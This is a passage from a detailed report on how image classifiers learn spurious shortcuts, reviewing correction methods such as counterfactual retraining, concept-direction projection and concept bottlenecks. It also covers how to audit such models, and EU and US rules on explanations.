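Software can also create the missing exceptions by giving training pictures new backgrounds, as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes. On an artificial test with four kinds of vehicle in four settings, most standard methods failed almost completely. This method matched the overall accuracy of the best competitor, which needed exact outlines of the vehicles. However, the researchers designed the test themselves, and the method helps only if the background is the problem.

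Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, propose a method that doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut first. They call it counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), and it has four steps:

1. Software alters a training picture until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who may be a person, compares the two pictures and judges whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
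3. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

Suppose a classifier for blond hair relies on gender. When the software tries to change a picture from "blond" to "not blond", it may produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the picture becomes a new training example from the rare group, blond men. The teacher must be able to recognize blond hair but needs no training in data science.

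The researchers tested this on microscope pictures of follicles in rats' ovaries. Biologists distinguish early from growing follicles by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The original network relied on size. CFKD raised the network's average group accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the four combinations of stage and size) from 65.9% to 83.9%.

The method depends heavily on the teacher and the picture generator. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance. With three other generators, accuracy on tumour pictures stayed at 55% or fell, while the researchers' preferred generator raised it to 79%. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it instead. Human teachers also improved a network, but the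 researchers tested them only on artificial pictures of squares.

Mistaken counterexamples can do harm. If an edit turns a cow into something like a camel and the picture keeps the label "cow", the network learns that the animal's shape is unreliable. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculated how many such mistakes a simplified linear classifier can tolerate. Suppose the real feature matches the label in a share *p* of pictures, and one shortcut that the edits don't cover matches it in a share ρ. The classifier still gets every group right, as long as the real feature is intact, if the share of mistaken edits stays below

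$$\delta^{*} = \frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

With *p* at 0.95 and ρ at 0.90, the limit is about 5.6%. If the edits cover every shortcut, ρ becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. These figures don't apply directly to deep networks, although Alavi found the same kind of fragility in them. A developer should therefore have someone check a sample of the accepted edits by hand.

### Suppressing the concept's direction

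Retraining may be impossible if the training pictures are no longer available. The developer can then intervene in the activations, using a concept activation vector (CAV) like the one in TCAV. If *h* is the activations for a picture, *v* is the CAV scaled to length 1, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activations of pictures without the concept, the corrected activations are

$$h' = h - \big(v \cdot (h - \bar{h})\big)\, v$$

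This projection sets the amount of the concept to its average level in clean pictures and doesn't change anything at right angles to the CAV. Suppose the CAV for a copyright tag is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a tagged picture has activations (3, 4, 2). These activations contain 5 units of the tag's direction. If clean pictures average 1 unit, the software subtracts 4 units and gets (0.6, 0.8, 2). The rest of the network then runs as usual.

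The projection can also remove useful information that lies partly along the same direction. Suppose a horse's outline raises the second activation by 1. After the projection, pictures with and without the outline differ by only 0.36 in that activation, so the network has lost much of its evidence for horses. A poor CAV makes this worse. If a CAV for saddles mostly represents horses, suppressing it removes information about the horse itself. Other parts of the network may also still carry the unwanted cue, as researchers found when they removed some neurons from the skin-cancer network.

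Bender's team compared several corrections, using 1,000 pictures for each of the first four tasks. P-ClArC uses the projection. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on the class score's sensitivity to the CAV. These are the average group accuracies:

| Task (shortcut) | No correction | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
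| Smiles (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumours (hospital) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles (size) | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The projection helped in all five tasks, but it left the smile classifier wrong about a third of the time. Group DRO did much worse than in Sagawa's experiments, probably because the rare groups in such small datasets contain very few pictures. An average can also hide poor accuracy in one group. Three groups at 90% and one at 46% would average 79%, about the same as CFKD's result for blond hair.

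Another method in the same family, A-ClArC, adds the concept's direction to activations during retraining so that the concept no longer predicts the label. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that A-ClArC reduced the spurious correlation in tests but lowered accuracy on pictures with and without the planted cue. A developer who suppresses a direction should therefore test the classifier on ordinary pictures as well as those with the cue.

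### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then chooses a label from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Its first stage, *g*, estimates ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Its second stage, *f*, turns these ten numbers into a grade from 0 to 3. The developer can train the stages separately or together. Joint training minimises

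$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong grades, the second penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance between them.

A radiologist can correct such a model while using it. Suppose the second stage calculates the grade as 0.5 + 1.2 × spurs + 0.8 × narrowing (invented weights). If the model scores spurs at 1 and narrowing at 0.5, it predicts a grade of 2.1. If the radiologist recognises the "spur" as a flaw in the image, she changes its score to 0, and the grade falls to 0.9. She can't do this with an ordinary network, because it has no single number for bone spurs for her to change.

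The bottleneck was at least as accurate as a standard network at grading knees. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 of a grade, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour, the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of pictures, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Training the stages separately raised the bottleneck's error to about 24%.

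In a simulation where software copied the right values from the dataset, correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, Koh and colleagues had to correct several groups of attributes before accuracy rose much, and they assumed that the person correcting the attributes made no mistakes. Corrections slightly increased the error of a knee model whose training had given too little weight to the concepts.

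The choice of which concepts to correct also matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a good selection strategy could leave less than a tenth of the error that the existing method left after the same number of corrections. A useful control in such experiments is to apply the corrections to randomly reassigned concepts as well. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) did this and concluded from the comparison that the improvement depended on the concepts' meaning.

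To test whether a bottleneck resists shortcuts, Koh's team pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. The bottleneck's first stage predicts attributes such as black wings, which many species share, so it was trained on them against many backgrounds. The bottleneck still misclassified almost half the pictures, so it did not solve the problem.

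### Label information that leaks through

The bottleneck is useful to an auditor only if each of its numbers measures the concept it is named after. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed with handwritten digits how this can fail. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The pictures contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were always zero and the model should have done no better than 50%, but it was right 69% of the time.

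The first stage outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its score for "4" may be 0.03, while the 0's is 0.001. The second stage can use these differences to identify the digit. Researchers call this leakage. It occurred even though Mahinpei's team had trained the first stage without information about which numbers were odd or even. In a medical model, the score for "bone spur" could likewise carry information about the hospital, and an auditor who read the second stage's weights would think the model relied on bone spurs.

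Rounding the concept scores to yes or no reduces leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% in experiments where the concepts had nothing to do with the label. But a long enough list of rounded concepts can still leak information, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with random, meaningless concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also notes that bottlenecks trained on random words are much more accurate than chance.

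*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two practical tests. In one, the developer shuffles the concepts and retrains the model, whose accuracy should then be no better than chance, or 10% with ten classes. In the other, the developer replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values. If accuracy falls, the second stage was using something other than the concepts' meaning. High concept accuracy does not replace these tests. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) concludes that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection.

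### Concepts predicted from the background

A bottleneck can also move the shortcut into its first stage. If red fruit usually lies in a bowl, the model may learn to predict "red fruit" from the bowl. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested for this by changing parts of the picture that should be irrelevant to a concept. In one test, they covered the region belonging to a different concept and measured how much the first concept's score changed. Many of the models responded to irrelevant regions, even on datasets without shortcuts. An auditor can run this test with only the concept scores and outlines of the relevant regions.

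Spatially grounded bottlenecks try to prevent the problem by predicting concepts separately for each region. In the model that Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, designed, software cuts the picture into regions such as a bird or a stretch of water. The score for class *y* is a weighted sum of the regions' scores:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y}$$

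Here $g_{i,y}$ is the evidence from region *i* and $\alpha_{i,y}$ is the region's weight. An auditor can read off how much the water contributed to "waterbird". These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and on artificial pictures of dogs in snow or jungle:

| Model | Waterbirds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Label-free bottleneck (no human concept labels) | 54.6% | 46.7% |
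| Post-hoc bottleneck (added to a trained network) | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Eisenberg's regional bottleneck | 72.0% | 87.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| DFR | 92.9% | Not reported |

The two bottlenecks that treat the picture as a whole did worse than the ordinary classifier. If "snow" is among a model's concepts, the second stage can use it as a shortcut. Eisenberg's model did better, but its accuracy on Waterbirds barely changed when the researchers removed the training term that ties its concept scores to their names. The improvement seems to come from dividing the picture into regions rather than from naming concepts. The model fails if the software misses the bird or merges it with the water.

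Concept labels also take a lot of work to produce. Labelling every attribute in Koh's 11,788 bird pictures would take about 1.3 million yes-or-no answers. To avoid some of the noise in the existing labels, Koh's team gave every bird of a species the same attributes, which mislabels birds that are atypical of their species. Language models can now supply many of the labels, but someone still has to check them.

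Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, add that small changes to a picture can alter the predicted concepts while the label stays the same. They compared ten designs on six properties, including leakage, robustness and response to corrections, and none had all six. Their account of leakage calls for some caution, because they say rounded scores leak more than probabilities, while Mahinpei's team concluded the reverse.

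A concept bottleneck is most attractive when experts already base their decisions on an agreed list of signs, as with arthritis, and will be present to correct the model. If the only aim is to remove a known background shortcut, the Waterbirds results favour DFR or Group DRO.

### When one correction exposes another shortcut

Most of these experiments involve a single known shortcut, but real pictures contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), named after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up, introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for testing whether a classifier can tell city cars from country cars. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures.

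The researchers measured how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when a cue didn't match:

| Training | Usual accuracy | Drop, wrong background | Drop, wrong object | Drop, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
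| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When the developers knew only about the background, Group DRO largely fixed that problem but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object. A test of backgrounds alone would have shown only the improvement. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture and combines their outputs. It avoided the trade-off, but the developer has to know every type of shortcut in advance.

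The same study found a similar pattern in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised one network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After the researchers retrained its last layer to rely less on texture, the watermark raised accuracy by 36 points. That class has only 50 test pictures, so the difference is three cartons, and the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

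Alavi offers an explanation that doesn't require the network to rely more on the second shortcut. In his simplified model, each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the right answer. Suppose a city car adds 2, a city background adds 1.5, and a cow as the second object subtracts 3. The total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. Once training has removed the influence of the background, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier is wrong because the background no longer helps offset the cow.

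For the hardest group, a cow on a country background, the total improves from −2.5 to −1, but the classifier still gets it wrong. Alavi proved that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can make other groups worse. This matches the table, where the drop when both cues were wrong shrank each time.

He also built a procedure that proposes cues from the classifier's mistakes, edits them and retrains the classifier until no edit changes the scores more than irrelevant edits do. With a library of the right edits, it beat, on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars, methods that use group labels. With automatically generated edits, it outperformed ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

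### Repeating the full audit

A developer who retests only the original shortcut can miss all of this. Suppose a cow classifier relied on grass and, less obviously, on ear tags. These are its (invented) accuracies before and after retraining with swapped backgrounds:

| Test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass, with ear tags | 98% | 96% |
| Cows on sand, with ear tags | 60% | 94% |
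| Cows on grass, without ear tags | 90% | 70% |
| Cows on sand, without ear tags | 20% | 68% |

The correction looks almost perfect if every cow in the retest has a tag, and worst-group accuracy rises from 20% to 68%. But the classifier is now less accurate on untagged cows on grass, which matters a lot to a farmer who doesn't use tags. This drop shows up only when accuracy is compared for every group.

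The auditor should therefore repeat the whole audit, including the tests that the old classifier passed. She needs new pictures from the place where the classifier will run, because the developer may have fitted the correction to the old ones.

Pictures with rare combinations of label and cues need to be collected deliberately. If two cues each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, both fail to match it in only one picture in 400, or about five in a random test set of 2,000. Two labels and two cues make eight groups, so collecting 100 pictures of each would take 800, and every further cue would double that number.

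As in the first audit, the auditor should also change cues together and compare scores as well as answers. If the developer has retrained the whole network, the auditor has to fit new CAVs and repeat concept discovery, because the old directions may no longer represent the same things. If the classifier now performs worse on a group, the developer needs to correct both shortcuts in the same round of training, and the auditor needs another set of new pictures to test the result.

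## When to require a concept explanation

A hospital, school district, court or regulator can always ask for accuracy figures. Deciding whether to demand a concept explanation too is harder, because a full audit, repeated after every correction, requires specialists, labelled pictures and often access to activations that a supplier would rather not share.

### Reasons to ask for one

Measuring accuracy on past data can't reveal a shortcut that works on that data. Testing the pneumonia network on more pictures from the same two hospitals would still have given an inflated AUC.

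A named concept also gives people something to dispute. A job applicant can do little with the news that software scored her conscientiousness at 62. If she learns that a bookshelf raises the score, she can object that books on a wall have nothing to do with the job, or ask for another interview in front of a plain background. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer group BEUC, argues about automated decisions in general that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken refusal if they can't see why a company refused them.

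A concept explanation can find the cause of a harm only if it names the right concept. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shows how an explanation can name the wrong one. US courts use a secret formula called COMPAS to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But criminal history and age are correlated with race, so a formula that uses only those two can produce the same pattern. A defendant who relied on such an explanation might challenge a feature the formula doesn't use.

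Finally, a problem is easier to fix when its cause is known. If a clinic knows that ink markings cause its network's false alarms, it can photograph moles before marking them. If it doesn't know the cause, it can still reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more melanomas.

### Whether testing on site is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments, such as aspirin, that worked before anyone knew why. He thought doctors should ask for good evidence that a system is accurate in a particular use rather than insist on an explanation. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health that current methods can't reliably explain individual predictions, and that thorough validation protects patients better.

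This objection is mostly right. A test at a second hospital revealed the problem with the COVID-19 networks before anyone had worked out what they were responding to. For such a test, testers don't need access to the model's internals or a prior guess about the shortcut. Buyers should therefore ask first for local results, broken down by group.

But local testing is slow when the important cases are rare. Suppose 1% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a fifth of those patients have no drain. The hospital would need about 25,000 consecutive X-rays to find 50 such patients, and if the model detected half of them, the margin of error on that detection rate would still be about 14 percentage points. If an audit has shown that the model responds to drains, staff can search the archive for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

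The comparison with aspirin also has a weakness, because aspirin acts on the patient's body, which stays the same when the hospital buys a new scanner, while a shortcut depends on the hospital's equipment and routines. A good local test result can therefore stop being valid within a day. A hospital that knows its model responds to scanner settings can test again when those settings change. A local test of average accuracy can also miss a shortcut that still works at the new hospital, such as inferring a patient's sex.

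### False confidence

An explanation can also make a bad model look trustworthy. Heat maps didn't stop biased models from misleading doctors. In the 200-person study of dog classifiers, people who got no warning failed to reject the flawed network, regardless of which explanation they saw.

Rudin also argues that if an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She also shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem, so a buyer who receives heat maps should also ask for the maps of some wrong labels.

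Her argument about agreement applies to a second model that imitates the first. It doesn't apply to tests that run an edited picture through the classifier itself, or to TCAV scores, which come from the classifier's own gradients. Those tests have other weaknesses, but an auditor can check for them.

It also matters who receives the explanation and what they can do with it. A doctor treating a patient can't check the heat map shown beside a prediction, but an auditor can remove the highlighted object and run the classifier on the edited picture. The participants in the dog study had to judge the classifier as an auditor would, but they couldn't edit the pictures. The evidence of false confidence is therefore a strong reason not to accept heat maps as a safety feature, but a weaker reason not to commission a concept test before buying. A buyer who commissions a test should ask for the results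 of the edits, not just a picture of what the model supposedly relied on.

### Interpretable models from the start

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. Her main example is a list of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

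She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require suppliers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. One purpose is to change incentives, because a company that sells predictions doesn't necessarily bear the consequences of bad ones.

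Most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, although she thinks some forms of it needn't reduce accuracy. The concept bottlenecks that Koh's team built give a rough idea of how her stricter rule would work for pictures. The rule would have forbidden the standard network for grading knees, where the bottleneck had the lower error, but allowed it for birds, where the best bottleneck made more mistakes. But a bottleneck can leak information through its concept scores, so a supplier could meet the rule with a model that is called interpretable but isn't.

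The weaker rule seems better suited to image classifiers. It would let a hospital see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a model that a radiologist can correct, and decide whether to accept that loss. Buyers can also put the same requirement in a tender without waiting for legislation.

### Would a concept test have prevented the harm?

The answer differs a great deal between the cases:

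| Harm or error | Is the misused feature known? | Could a concept test have found it beforehand? | Would that have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after face searches | No | Perhaps a general weakness, such as hair, but not a particular false match | Probably not, because police failed to corroborate the match |
| Guns drawn at Kenwood High School | No, only two untested explanations | Perhaps, with edited pictures of hands and shiny bags | Only if the company had then fixed the model |
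| "Gorilla" label in Google Photos | No | Perhaps, but accuracy by skin tone would have been simpler | Probably, if Google had acted on the result |
| Hiring scores that change with a bookshelf | Yes | Yes, by editing video clips | Unclear, because no rejected applicant is known |
| Raciness scores that rise with a bra | Yes, for the tools tested | Yes, with a few photographs | Unclear, because nobody has tied the tools to a particular loss |
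| Fatal crash in Tempe | Yes, but the fault lay in design rules | No, but a review of the design could have | Possibly, if Uber had changed the rules |
| False melanoma alarms caused by ink | Yes | Yes | No patient is known to have suffered |
| Collapsed lungs missed without a drain | Strongly suspected | Yes | No patient is known to have suffered |

A concept test would have helped least in the rows with the worst outcomes, where people ignored procedure or lacked a good one. An officer left contrary evidence out of a warrant application, a principal passed along a cancelled alert, and a safety operator watched television on her phone. The judge in the Kentucky case objected to the lack of corroboration, which a better understanding of the software would not have provided.

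Better software would still have meant fewer chances to make such mistakes, because without a false alert no one at Kenwood would have had anything to pass on. But a concept test improves the software only if it finds the fault and the supplier repairs it, whereas a rule that a cancellation must reach everyone who saw the alert works for every false alert, whatever caused it.

Concept tests worked best on medical models with no known victims. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that the harm is rare, since a diagnosis missed because the model relied on a shortcut looks like an ordinary oversight. Still, anyone who wants to require these tests should argue from the medical studies rather than the wrongful arrests.

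A concept test is worth requiring when a shortcut is plausible, a mistake would be serious, and accuracy by group can't show whether the model uses the shortcut, because exceptions are rare or nobody has recorded the relevant property. A hospital considering an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere will often be in this position. A police force choosing face recognition software more urgently needs false positive rates by group, measured at its own threshold and database size, and a corroboration rule that its officers follow. A school district should find out how many alerts its reviewers will have to dismiss each day, and rehearse what happens after they dismiss one. A court that has to decide why a model made a particular error needs the stored picture, the software version and permission to run altered copies of the picture through it, so it should order the picture and software preserved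 early in the case.

### What European law requires

None of the European or American official texts discussed here explicitly requires a supplier to name the visual concepts its model relies on, but several require information that would help an auditor find them.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring and remote biometric identification, which includes many face searches. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties:

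| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

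So at the end of 2026, a supplier of X-ray software has no duties under the Act's high-risk requirements. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A supplier that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, so how demanding the tests are in practice will largely depend on the missing standards.

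Under *Article 13* of the EU AI Act, suppliers will have to tell the organisations that use their systems how accurate they are, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. They must also describe performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and any ability of the system to explain its output "where applicable". A supplier that knows its network mistakes ink for melanoma would presumably have to disclose this. A supplier that has never checked for such errors could say it didn't know about them, but after so many published studies, it would be hard to argue that errors caused by hospital markers and chest drains weren't foreseeable.

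*Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that suppliers must prepare, including the origin of the training data, the labelling procedure, the assumptions behind the main design choices, accuracy for specific groups, and signed and dated test reports. Uber's assumption about where pedestrians cross is a design choice that belongs in such a file. The list also includes "the relevance of the different parameters", which helps an auditor understand a formula with ten inputs but is of little help for a network with millions of weights.

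*Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But European or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this check if they consider it disproportionate, even though it might prevent wrongful arrests.

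*Article 86* gives individuals a separate right to ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could use this right and argue that a bookshelf which changed her score was a main element of the decision. If a diagnostic device misread a patient's scan, the patient generally couldn't use this right, because medical devices come under Annex I.

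This right may not be usable yet. Sozialministerium (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the right's starting date, and the later postponement doesn't mention Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date hasn't changed. However, the postponement includes the rules that define a high-risk system, and the exemption for older systems covers the organisations that use them. A company could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation before December 2027, and a court will probably have to decide.

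Regulators have stronger tools than individuals do. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, but the Office mainly has authority over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and systems that belong to very large online platforms. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a supplier's documentation through the market surveillance authority. Under the amendment, organisations that use AI may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. That should make it easier for a hospital to measure accuracy by group.

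### The phone contract case

Data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and gives the person affected a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good.

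In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company responsible must explain to the customer "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation should let her tell which of her data went into the assessment and how the company used it. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this duty, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. A company also cannot refuse just by citing a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

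Rudin complained in 2018 that European law didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. Given the words "actually applied" in this ruling, an explanation that merely imitates the model's answers, as ProPublica's version of COMPAS did, probably isn't enough.

Applying the ruling to pictures is harder. A credit check uses named facts, such as income and unpaid bills, so listing them explains much of the decision. A video interview is a single item of personal data. Telling applicants that the company used their video doesn't reveal whether their face, voice or bookshelf affected the score. A court could decide that explaining "how" a company used a video includes identifying the main visual cues, but the ruling doesn't settle this.

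The right is also narrow. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) defines automated decisions as those made without meaningful human involvement, so a decision falls outside the definition if a radiologist reads the scan herself or a recruiter seriously reviews the video. Even a full explanation may not show whether the decision was wrong, which is what people most want to know. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay, relays an argument by three German researchers that the most popular explanation methods can't establish this. A concept test can likewise show that a model relies on ink, but not whether a particular mole is benign.

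### US guidance on medical devices

American regulators ask for evidence of performance more than for explanations. In draft guidance from January 2025 on software with AI functions, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe the model, its data and its performance in relevant groups of patients. In their 2024 principles on transparency, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts called for information about a device's logic when it is available. Neither document is binding.

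US law comes closest to requiring explanations in a 2016 exemption for software that advises doctors. Some of this software isn't regulated as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so its makers can't avoid regulation by making it explainable. A US hospital that wants concept-level evidence will have to ask for it in the purchase contract.

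### What an audit report should contain

An adequate report lets another auditor repeat the tests and lets the buyer see what nobody tested. It should contain:

1. The model's exact version and threshold, its intended use, the date of the audit, who paid for it, and whether the auditors had access to answers, scores, activations or weights.
2. The origin of the training pictures, including which hospitals or cameras they came from, who labelled them, and how often each suspected cue appears with each label.
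3. Accuracy on new pictures from the place of use, with false positives and false negatives listed separately for each group, the number of pictures in each group, and confidence intervals.
4. Every cue the auditors suspected and how they came to suspect it, including the results of any open-ended search and the patterns they couldn't name. "We found no shortcuts" means nothing without this list.
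5. For each important cue, the results of adding it, removing it and making a control edit. The report should give changes in scores as well as answers, and include tests of several cues together.
6. For each TCAV score, the concept pictures and comparison pictures, the layers tested, the comparison with random concepts, the spread between runs, and evidence of what the CAV responds to.
7. For any heat maps, examples for wrong labels as well as right ones, a comparison with maps from a network with random weights, and proof that changing the marked area changes the prediction.
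8. The accuracy of the best interpretable model that the supplier or auditors tried on the same pictures.
9. Any corrections to the model, with results for every group before and after.
10. What people do with the output: who checks it, what other evidence they need before acting, how a cancellation reaches everyone who saw the alert, and how an affected person can object. Attendance records or a drill should show that staff know the procedure.
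11. Which pictures, scores and software versions the organisation stores, for how long, and which changes (a new scanner, camera, threshold or software update) require a new audit.
12. The groups, cues and conditions that the auditors couldn't test, and the uses that the buyer should rule out until somebody has tested them.
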